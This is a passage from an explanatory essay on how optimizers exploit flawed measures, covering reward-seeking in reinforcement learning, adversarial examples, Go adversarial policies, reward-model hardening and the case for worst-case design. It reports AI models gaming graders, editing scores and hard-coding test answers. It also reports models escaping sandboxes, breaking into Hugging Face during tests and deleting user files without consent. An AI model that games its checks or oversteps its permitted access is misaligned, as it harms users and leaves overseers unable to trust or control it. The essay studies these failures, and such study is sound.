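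The result holds under two main conditions. Reasoning about reward must give an advantage on average, and it must carry over at least as well as direct skill does. The essay calls the model's assumptions unrealistic in several ways. For example, in the model, each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help attempts that reason about reward. The essay proposes experiments with small language models to test whether the quantities in the model describe real training.

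A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour many general abilities, including careful reading and understanding what users want. Reward-seeking benefits from variety only where it scores better than these abilities, which is most likely when graders reward something other than good work. Another commenter wanted the model to include how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking depends on skills specific to each environment anyway, training may just improve those skills.

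Højmark and colleagues give a reason why more varied training cases might not remove reward-seeking once it exists. Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson by adding cases where following that lesson scores poorly. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader also scores well on the new cases, so training doesn't penalize it.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general theory in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). Their framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Most arguments about why traits spread in training are still qualitative, and such measurements give researchers a common way to compare and test them.

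The traits a model has before reinforcement learning also matter. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how they affect the outcome, and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Developers might therefore reduce reward-seeking by making it rarer, or better motives more common, before this training begins. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that lead a model to score as well as possible in training, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting gives the model instructions during training that permit the behaviour the grader rewards. A model with good motives can then earn reward without going against its instructions, so training is less likely to replace those motives.

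### From pleasing a grader to finding its errors

A model optimizing for its grader's approval still has to find the grader's errors. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports on four "vulnerability games", each with a built-in loophole that the instructions don't tell the model to use. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes. For example, they copied text to raise an automatic quality score, overstated how sure they were of their answers when their own assessment counted, or altered a score that they could edit. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who monitored only that performance would not have noticed the exploitation.

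The exploits transferred to other games to a limited extent, and other models could learn them by training on the first model's outputs. But a model could have found these loopholes by trial and error, so learning to use one does not establish that it represented the grader. Success at a game with a single loophole also doesn't show that the model would find the largest error among many.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether teaching a model good values beforehand would prevent this kind of learning. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, in coding environments where it could cheat. They then gave it programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating or by writing code to fit the faulty test. Its rate of cheating on one set of problems rose from 3 to 38 per cent.

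Other versions of the model had first learned five rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They still learned to cheat on the coding problems, even when the experimenters continued to reward them for following the rules. However, they cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike the training environments. This is evidence against the hope that a model's values will steer it away from exploits during training, although a small model trained on a few rules is a poor stand-in for the reflective agent Turner describes.

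More capable models sometimes look for information about their graders. On the tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of samples. They also cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The model used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model evaluated with the same set-up. This is the clearest sign of anticipation in the evidence so far, because the model sought out facts about its measure and could use them to choose what to submit.

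Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code. It describes this misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent".

How much a model can learn by inspecting its grader also depends on the kind of grader. The code of a test script shows exactly what it checks, so a model that reads it may see at once how to pass without doing the work. A reward model's errors come from the combined effect of billions of numbers, and reading those numbers would not reveal which essay it overrates most. A model would have to predict the reward model's scores or try many outputs. Experimenters could test how well it does this by building a measure with known errors of different sizes and rarities, then comparing the largest error that a reward-seeking model finds with the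 largest that blind search finds in the same number of attempts.

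## Whether learned measures can be hardened as fast as search improves

A developer who suspects that a system will look for errors in its grader can try to find and fix those errors first. Researchers have worked on a similar problem in image classifiers for more than a decade. Correct labels for images are easy to state and usually easy to check, so the researchers' record gives some idea of how hard it is to make a learned measure withstand search.

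### Small changes that fool an image classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a trained network get it wrong. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, showed one in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a July 2024 talk at the Vienna Alignment Workshop. A classifier recognized a photograph of a tabby cat with 88 per cent confidence. After a change people can hardly see, it labelled the photograph guacamole with 99 per cent confidence.

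Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label, and let the loss L be large when the classifier gets the label wrong. A test of average accuracy takes images as they come. An attacker looks for the altered image with the largest loss:

max L(f(x + δ), y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction.

Here δ is the list of changes to the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the usual limit ε is 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker calculates which direction to change each value to increase the loss, moves each one slightly that way, and repeats. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but changes the network instead of the picture.

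A simplified classifier shows why accuracy on ordinary pictures, or even on pictures with random noise, is weak evidence of accuracy under attack. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results and decides by the total. Random changes of 8 steps up or down mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by about 8 × √3,072, or 440. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total moves by 8 × 3,072, or about 25,000, which is 55 times as far. Random noise would practically never match every sign, but an attacker who knows the weights can do so at the first attempt. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly for changes this small.

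### A decade of defences

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it the right labels for the altered pictures. Other defences are meant to clean up a picture before the network classifies it, or to detect tampering.

Carlini told the workshop that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress. He had broken many published defences, and he demonstrated this on one presented at a leading security conference that year. The defended classifier was 92 per cent accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. When he ran the attack that came with the defence, accuracy appeared to rise to 100 per cent on the images he tested. He reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction helped the classifier, following it in the opposite direction should hurt it.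 He changed one character of the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

Mistakes like this should be easy to catch, because anyone who can train a network can also attack it by following a gradient. Nobody can find all the bugs in an ordinary program with that method.

Carlini also looked at the best accuracy under attack that the field had achieved. It had been rising steadily until 2020, when researchers introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At that rate it would have reached about 90 per cent by the time of his talk, but it levelled off.

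Those figures are from 2024, but RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, had no newer entries two years later. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust model correctly classifies 75.28 per cent of pictures under attack and 93.6 per cent of unaltered ones, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 per cent of unaltered pictures right. The lack of new entries may reflect researchers moving on to other problems as well as the difficulty of this one.

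Hardening also makes a classifier worse on ordinary inputs. Bunzel found that defended networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or similar design on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. If reward models behave the same way, a developer may have to accept a larger average-case error to get a smaller worst-case error.

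Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether more computing power would make networks resist adversarial attack. They raised the best accuracy under attack from 71 to 74 per cent, and fitted curves to predict the effect of larger networks and more data. The curves level off near 90 per cent. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed. This projection extrapolates far beyond their data and assumes the training methods of 2024, so a better method could overturn it.

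Human accuracy was only about 90 per cent in their small study, because some of the altered pictures no longer looked like the objects they were labelled as. Carlini's remark that any five-year-old could solve the problem is true of the cat but not of every picture in the benchmark, so the raw scores somewhat overstate the gap between classifiers and humans.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

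Networks might stop having such errors once they are good enough at their task. Go programs are a favourable case for this, because they play far better than any human and learn from games against an opponent that is trying to beat them. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, combines a search through possible continuations with a network that estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position. This estimate is a learned measure, and it is very accurate in ordinary games.

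Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other networks to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It was an anticipating optimizer by design, because it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when planning its own moves.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing when doing so could change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

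The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture them. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker was trained with 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 97 per cent of games even when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best humans. Human amateurs could beat the attacker, so it was winning by exploiting an error and not by playing good Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it unaided to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games.

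In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The attacker soon won almost no games, but it recovered after more training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. One was to train the program and an attacker against each other for nine rounds, and the other was to build a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of network. The table shows how often the ring attack won after the attacker had trained against each program.

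| Program | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, also trained on newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
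| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

(The figure of 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the experiments by FAR AI, the organization that ran them.)

Training KataGo on an attack protected it well against that attack. After nine rounds, it lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had already met. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's compute, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and people find these variations about equally easy to handle. KataGo learned to deal with each variation without learning the general idea. One attacker also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture.

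Some of the results favour the defender. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games won only 4 per cent when KataGo examined eight times as many positions. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Fixing a known exploit therefore takes relatively little computing, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. But the defender has to find the exploits before an opponent does, and that takes far more computing. A defence that only increases the computing an attack needs also depends on a limit to what optimizers can do, and that limit may not last.

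### Hardening a reward model

For a reward model, the equivalent of an adversarial example is a bad answer with a high score. A language model in training is in a similar position to the Go attackers, because it receives a score for everything it tries.

One early defence was to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that an exploit has to work on most of them. If an exploit had an independent 10 per cent chance of working on each of five models, it would work on all five only once in 100,000 times. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes, and if they share all their errors, five are no better than one. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), in experiments such ensembles could slow reward hacking but not prevent it.

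The same paper describes a more direct defence. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find answers that fooled leading reward models, then added these answers to the training data. The retrained models were harder to exploit and produced better policies. Older methods of attacking text classifiers had usually failed against reward models, so a developer relying on them would have overestimated the reward models' robustness.

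Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic, so that it errs toward low scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy can then optimize the score without any penalty for leaving the reference policy. The paper also explains that adversarial training can be unstable because the policy has to adapt to a reward model that keeps changing.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares policies trained against ordinary and hardened reward models, using language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Those trained against hardened reward models tended to stay closer to the reference policy. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred such a policy's answers 58 per cent of the time and the original model's 37 per cent of the time. Strong hardening was not significantly better than moderate hardening. A policy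 would probably stay closer to the reference policy if it found fewer exploits, but also if its reward model gave most answers similar scores. The AI judge may also share some of the reward model's errors.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to exploit a fixed reward model and another, the Auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity. They then used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training a policy. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks also began to flatter users more, though it was never rewarded for flattery. An Auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others. This transfer is more encouraging than the results in Go, where defences often failed against variations of a single attack. But the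 Auditor is also a learned network, so the adjusted reward is a new measure with its own errors.

The hardened reward models withstood the researchers' optimization, but the hardened Go programs also withstood the attacks they had trained on. A stricter test would be to freeze the hardened reward model, train a new attacker against it with a large budget, and have people check the highest-scoring answers.

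Such tests are harder to run on text than on images. Carlini said he could find out in two days whether an image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, argues that the field's shift to language models has made its situation worse. Carlini did see one possible advantage for defenders. An attacker can adjust an image in about a million continuous dimensions, whereas a text has perhaps a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary, so there may be fewer ways to attack it.

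### Whether developers can label exploits and train them away

FAR AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that errors in a model that grades an AI system can be more dangerous than errors in the finished system itself. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI use helper models, such as graders, to train or check it. If a helper supplies the reward, training encourages the main system to exploit the helper's errors, and it may end up with the wrong aims. By contrast, an aligned system that outsiders can sometimes fool is not necessarily dangerous, and it may be able to fix its own weaknesses.

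FAR AI therefore rates the risk as high when a learned reward model trains the main system, and lower when the main system only imitates demonstrations or a helper only audits the result. The article gives a 20 per cent chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45 per cent that they will do so afterwards, and 35 per cent that they never will. "Solving" it here means that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so smaller errors would be acceptable. FAR AI puts more hope in alignment methods that still work when helpers have errors.

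Cryptography is a precedent for a late solution. Codebreakers broke cipher after cipher for much of history, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 2001, still has no known practical break.

In the online discussion of the article, a commenter replied that training on human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model, provided that people keep supplying new feedback. If the policy learns an exploit, the exploit will appear in its answers, people will mark those answers down, and developers can retrain the reward model. The reward model only has to be accurate about the answers that the current policy tends to give, and each round of labels makes a little more optimization safe. A less robust reward model therefore needs more labels, so the commenter treated robustness as a question of sample efficiency and expected larger models to need fewer labels.

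The number of labels needed depends on how well each correction generalizes. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 exploitable errors. If each round of labels fixes half of the remaining errors, about one will be left after ten rounds. If each round fixes only the exploit that people saw, fixing them all will take 1,000 rounds. The Go programs were closer to the slow case. Reward models may do better, and labelling a planner's own behaviour helped in one of the robot experiments.

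One of the article's co-authors thought developers might not be able to collect labels fast enough, especially when training a system to do things that people can't. Training might reward bad behaviour before there are enough labels to correct it, and later training might teach the system to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. To avoid this, developers could return the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each correction and retrain it with the improved reward model. The final policy would then never have been rewarded for the exploit, but training would take longer. The commenter expected exploits of a reward model to be mostly harmless, and thought developers would have commercial reasons to fix them early.

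The commenter's argument is most convincing for blind optimization. Reinforcement learning makes a high-reward exploit common, so it turns up in the samples that people label. An optimizer that anticipates its measure might use an exploit only where it expects nobody to look.

The argument fails when the labeller shares the error. Let H(x) be the score that the labeller would give to x. The measure's error then has two parts:

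M(x) − G(x) = [M(x) − H(x)] + [H(x) − G(x)].

The first part is the reward model's failure to predict the labeller, which new labels reduce. The second part is the labeller's own mistake, which more labels from the same person do not change. As the first part shrinks, more of the remaining exploits are ones that fool people, and labelling such an exploit only confirms its high score. For example, a robot trained on human judgements learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. More judgements from people who saw the same misleading view would have rewarded the trick again. The commenter accepted that people have to be robust to the AI, but regarded this as a separate problem.

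### Measures built to hold on every input

Some image classifiers come with a guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter their answer for a given picture. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes DensePure, one of the best such methods in 2022. On ImageNet, it gave correct answers with this guarantee for 78 per cent of pictures. When the guarantee had to cover changes three times as large, which were still invisible to people, the figure fell to 55 per cent. Such guarantees cover only small changes to each picture, so they would offer little protection against an optimizer that can write any answer.

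A proof checker has a much broader guarantee. It is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a fixed set of rules. If the rules are sound and the program applies them correctly, no input can make it accept a proof of a false statement, even if the optimizer has read the checker's code and tries a billion proofs. The program could still contain a bug, but designers can keep its essential part small enough for people to inspect, which is impossible with the billions of numbers in a reward model.

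Let M(x) be 1 if the checker accepts an argument x and 0 otherwise, and let G(x) be 1 if the argument is correct and 0 otherwise. Then M(x) ≤ G(x) for every x. The checker may reject a correct argument, for example because the argument skips a step that any mathematician could fill in, but it never accepts an incorrect one. Stronger search therefore finds more accepted arguments, all of them correct.

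The weak point is the statement to prove. Suppose a developer who wants a program that sorts lists asks an AI for a program with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker correctly accepts the proof, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An optimizer looking for the easiest proof might well find this loophole. A person can at least read the requirement and notice what is missing.

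Many goals have no such formal statement. Carlini asked his audience for a mathematical function that is 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and said he didn't know how to write one. It would be just as hard to write one for honest advice or a good history essay. Developers can use a proof checker to check that a program meets its specification, but they still need people or learned measures to judge whether the specification describes what they want.

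## Whether to demand worst-case guarantees or correct failures as they appear

Nobody yet knows how to harden a reward model against every search, and most developers can't state their goal precisely enough for a proof checker to help. Developers therefore have to decide how much to demand of an imperfect measure before they use it. They can require evidence that no optimizer could find a disastrous error in it, or they can start with a measure that usually works and correct it when it fails.

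### What security-style reasoning asks of designers

A designer who wants such evidence has to state what information the searcher has and what it can reach, because nobody can test the claim that a grader is impossible to fool. A developer can test a narrower claim, for example that a policy with 10,000 attempts and access only to its own marks won't find an answer that the grader passes and experts would fail.

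Such a statement can easily leave something out. In an example from Arbital, a builder locks a password-checking program in a fortress and proves that it only ever replies yes or no. But the program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. An attacker who times the replies can work out the characters one by one. A password of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, but the attacker needs at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out random delays. The proof was correct but didn't cover timing. A grader that reveals only pass or fail could also leak information if a model can submit many attempts and compare the results.

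A designer who demands worst-case guarantees assumes that a searcher will find any flaw within its reach, however exotic. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every crash as a security flaw. By NASA's standards, a space probe's software must not crash when seven planets line up, even if they never will during the mission. Such a crash would show that the designers had misunderstood their own program. For a reward model, the equivalent is a string of nonsense that gets the maximum score. The designer would investigate it even if no policy had ever produced it.

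Testing a grader requires a searcher at least as strong as the system being graded, preferably run by outsiders, since designers tend to be reluctant to find fault with their own work. This is hard for a developer's most capable model because nothing stronger is available to attack the grader. A copy of the model could do it, but might hold back if it detected the test.

Finally, designers should avoid building systems that try to defeat their measures. In an example on Arbital, someone asks a security professional for an operating system that will stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world at stake. The professional's best response would be to ask them not to let so much depend on one operating system.

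### Adding terms to the objective

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 exchange in which Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, defended correcting failures as they appear. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun answered that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" to have no way of adding terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He said that societies do this to people and companies through laws, and he expected it to be easier with machines because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

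Russell thought this example supported his own case, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people and was lucky to be able to reset it. He also described fossil-fuel companies as profit maximizers that foresaw global warming decades ago and ran a successful campaign to keep burning carbon.

LeCun then said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was both very powerful and impossible to modify. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, worried that more capable agents can more easily exploit a flawed objective and do more damage when they do, which leaves little time to react.

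LeCun also suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives, much as one network in a generative adversarial network learns to detect the fake images that another produces. Bengio replied that this fails if the detecting network stays fixed, because the other network converges on a single kind of output. Corrections to an objective therefore have to keep up with the system optimizing it.

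In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Ben Pace discusses LeCun's remark about adding terms. He argues that someone who patches a flaw and then relaxes is assuming that no optimizer more powerful than human civilization will look for the next one. If a government computer system is insecure, an intruder may already be inside by the time anyone notices. Pace quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking behaviour in AI systems to an immune system. Such attempts work only while the suppressor understands more than what it is suppressing.

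Pace's own example of Google Search gives LeCun's view more support. Website owners try to work out how the ranking is computed and exploit it, and for a while most of Google's changes were meant to make this harder. These corrections kept the ranking useful even though people were anticipating how it worked. But the website owners were no cleverer than the people at Google, and a badly ranked page does little harm.

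### A flaw in one output in 10,000

Suppose that one in every 10,000 of a system's possible outputs has a flaw that the measure misses, and that a flawed output does 100 times as much harm as a good output does good. If the system picks outputs at random, the flaw reduces the expected value of the work by about 1 per cent. If a search finds and uses the flaw nine times in ten, the average harm per output is 90 times the value of a good output, or 9,000 times as large as before.

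The next table gives the share of chosen outputs that are flawed, assuming the flawed ones score highest. The last column shows the effect of a repair that removes nine-tenths of the flawed outputs.

| How the system chooses | Flawed, before repair | Flawed, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| One blind draw | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Best of 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Best of 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| Best of 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
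| Search that finds a flaw nine times in ten | 90% | 90% |

The repair cuts the loss from blind draws by 90%, but it does not reduce the loss from the search in the last row if the remaining flaws are as easy to predict as the ones it removed.

The total damage also depends on how quickly developers notice a failure and how much of the damage they can undo. Suppose the system produces 1,000 outputs a day, each adding 1 unit of value if it is good and removing 100 if it is flawed. A more cautious design would exclude the flaw but be 10 per cent less useful, which would lose 36,500 units over a year. The safest planner in the robot experiments had its return reduced by a similar share.

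| If developers correct the flaw instead | Flawed outputs before repair | Lasting cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blind draws, repaired after 30 days | 3 | 300 |
| Search, repaired after 30 days | 27,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Search, repaired after an hour | about 38 | 3,750 |
| Search, repaired after 30 days, 99% of harm undone | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Search, ten flaws in turn, an hour each | 375 | 37,500 |

Correcting failures as they appear leads to far smaller losses than demanding worst-case guarantees when nothing is searching for the flaw. When something is, correction is still the better choice if developers notice the failure within an hour or can undo nearly all the harm. But if each repair sends the search to another flaw, as Pace objects, ten flaws are enough to make caution the better choice, even if developers repair each one within an hour. And if one flawed output could do permanent damage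 on a huge scale, quick detection would not help, because the harm would come before the repair.

### Different reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) argues that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often confuse them. One reason is that something is optimizing against those people. If ten people check the actions that a misaligned AI proposes, the AI will probably find a harmful one that they miss. Blocking only some of the harmful actions they would miss achieves little, because the AI can still find one that remains.

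Another reason is that most of the available options may be bad. Many people fear that training will produce a misaligned system because misaligned systems are more common among those it could find. If half of those systems were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one, because gradient descent doesn't single out the misaligned ones. Shlegeris writes that he confused the two arguments until shortly before he wrote the essay.

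This distinction supports Quintin Pope's view that a training method should be judged by how often it works, but it doesn't support judging a reward model's errors by how often they occur, since gradient descent does push towards those errors.

Shlegeris's other reasons are mostly about which problems to work on. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message because a method that works even then will also work in easier conditions. Some researchers concentrate on scenarios where their work would make the most difference. If the chance of success p follows an S-shaped logistic curve as progress accumulates, a little extra progress raises p in proportion to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent, so the same work raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at even odds. A researcher therefore has reason to prepare for a world where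 the odds are closer to even, which is worse than an optimist expects and better than a pessimist expects.

When there are many possible failures, at least one can be likely to happen even if each is unlikely. If a hundred independent failures each have a 1 per cent chance of happening, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. People also tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

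The answer to someone who calls a failure far-fetched therefore depends on the case. If a system is optimizing against its designers, the designers can reply that it will select far-fetched actions. If the designers fear that training will go wrong by chance, they have to argue about the actual odds. A cryptographer can agree that the failure is unlikely and still want to solve it.

### When early failures give warning

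Rohin Shah hopes that AI systems will fail in unforeseen but survivable ways, and that these failures will lead people to foresee the more dangerous ones. In the discussion of Pace's essay, he also mentions the possibility that "band-aid" fixes will be enough, though he dislikes this argument because it is unclear what counts as a band-aid.

His hope is reasonable if small failures are visible, share causes with large ones and come first, and if developers can fix the cause before systems become much more capable. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a fault that makes it misbehave on 1 per cent of tasks, and the system then passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If the misbehaviour occurs at random, a faulty system would pass them all only about once in 23,000 times, so the chance that this system has the fault falls to about 1 in 200,000. But if a faulty system recognizes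 99 per cent of tests and behaves well on those, it passes all 1,000 about 90 per cent of the time, so the chance of a fault falls only from 10 to 9 per cent.

The failures that come to light may also be a biased sample. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI models that escaped from their sandboxes, the isolated environments they were meant to work in. Most seemed to have escaped to report that they had finished their tasks, so OpenAI found out. He notes that models may also escape for other reasons without anyone finding out.

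The public record also depends on what developers choose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That split probably reflects how openly companies report incidents more than how often their models misbehave.

### How developers found and fixed failures in 2026

Correcting failures as they appeared worked well when OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave such metaphors high rewards. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, and a feedback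 loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March and removed the faulty reward. The error lasted for several model generations, but it was easy to notice and did little harm.

A much more serious failure came in July. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the failure a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen models communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected service, but the models had found another way out by the day the work was finished.

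OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

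The models also tried to anticipate their grader, but they guessed wrong. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read public documents about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra attacks did not raise their scores. A search for high scores can therefore do harm even when it finds no error in the measure.

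Rarity gave less protection than usual because the models shared what they found. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests. If this cut the chance of finding a way out from 1 in 100 runs to 1 in 10,000, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one model would find it in 10,000 runs. A single success would be enough if that model could tell the others.

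OpenAI's remedies draw on both policies. It is adding rewards for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken, much as LeCun would recommend. It is also redesigning its systems so that breaking into one part doesn't give access to the rest, and staff must pause an activity if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. The repairs delayed training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

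Other cases show that detection and recovery can fall short. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two newly revealed incidents as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months later. According to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a summary of press reports, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. A business without a recent backup might not recover from such a loss.

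Searching for failures that nobody has reported can speed up detection. OpenAI has AI judges examine past conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. This method is weakest against failures that please users, such as flattery. Monitoring may also be getting harder. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations showed a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals about possible misbehaviour.

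In September, OpenAI published six more cases of misbehaviour from training and testing, along with a plan for more systematic disclosure. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that OpenAI doubted the industry could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer with its current alignment and monitoring methods.

### What worst-case standards cost

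A worst-case standard can rule out designs that are much better in practice. Suppose one design is worth 100 in ordinary conditions and −1,000 in one rare situation, while another is always worth 1. The worst-case standard selects the second. If nothing seeks out the rare situation, the first is better on average as long as that situation arises less than 9 per cent of the time. In the Alignment Forum discussion of Shlegeris's essay, one commenter argued that the design with the best worst case is usually unacceptably bad, and another expected most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible to solve.

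The standard may also permit only inaction, for example when a measure's errors are so large that no search is certain to produce a gain. Doing nothing is harmless for a robot that is meant to open a drawer, but a medical system that never recommended treatment would let patients die.

One compromise is to require good results in all but a small share of cases. Engineers who run large websites do this when they measure the delay that 99 per cent of requests stay below. This works for random faults, but an optimizer's search would lead to the remaining 1 per cent. A designer can also apply the worst-case standard to only part of the problem. Nobody can guarantee accurate predictions in every possible world, but one commenter observed that it is sensible to want a robot not to murder its owner even in the worst case.

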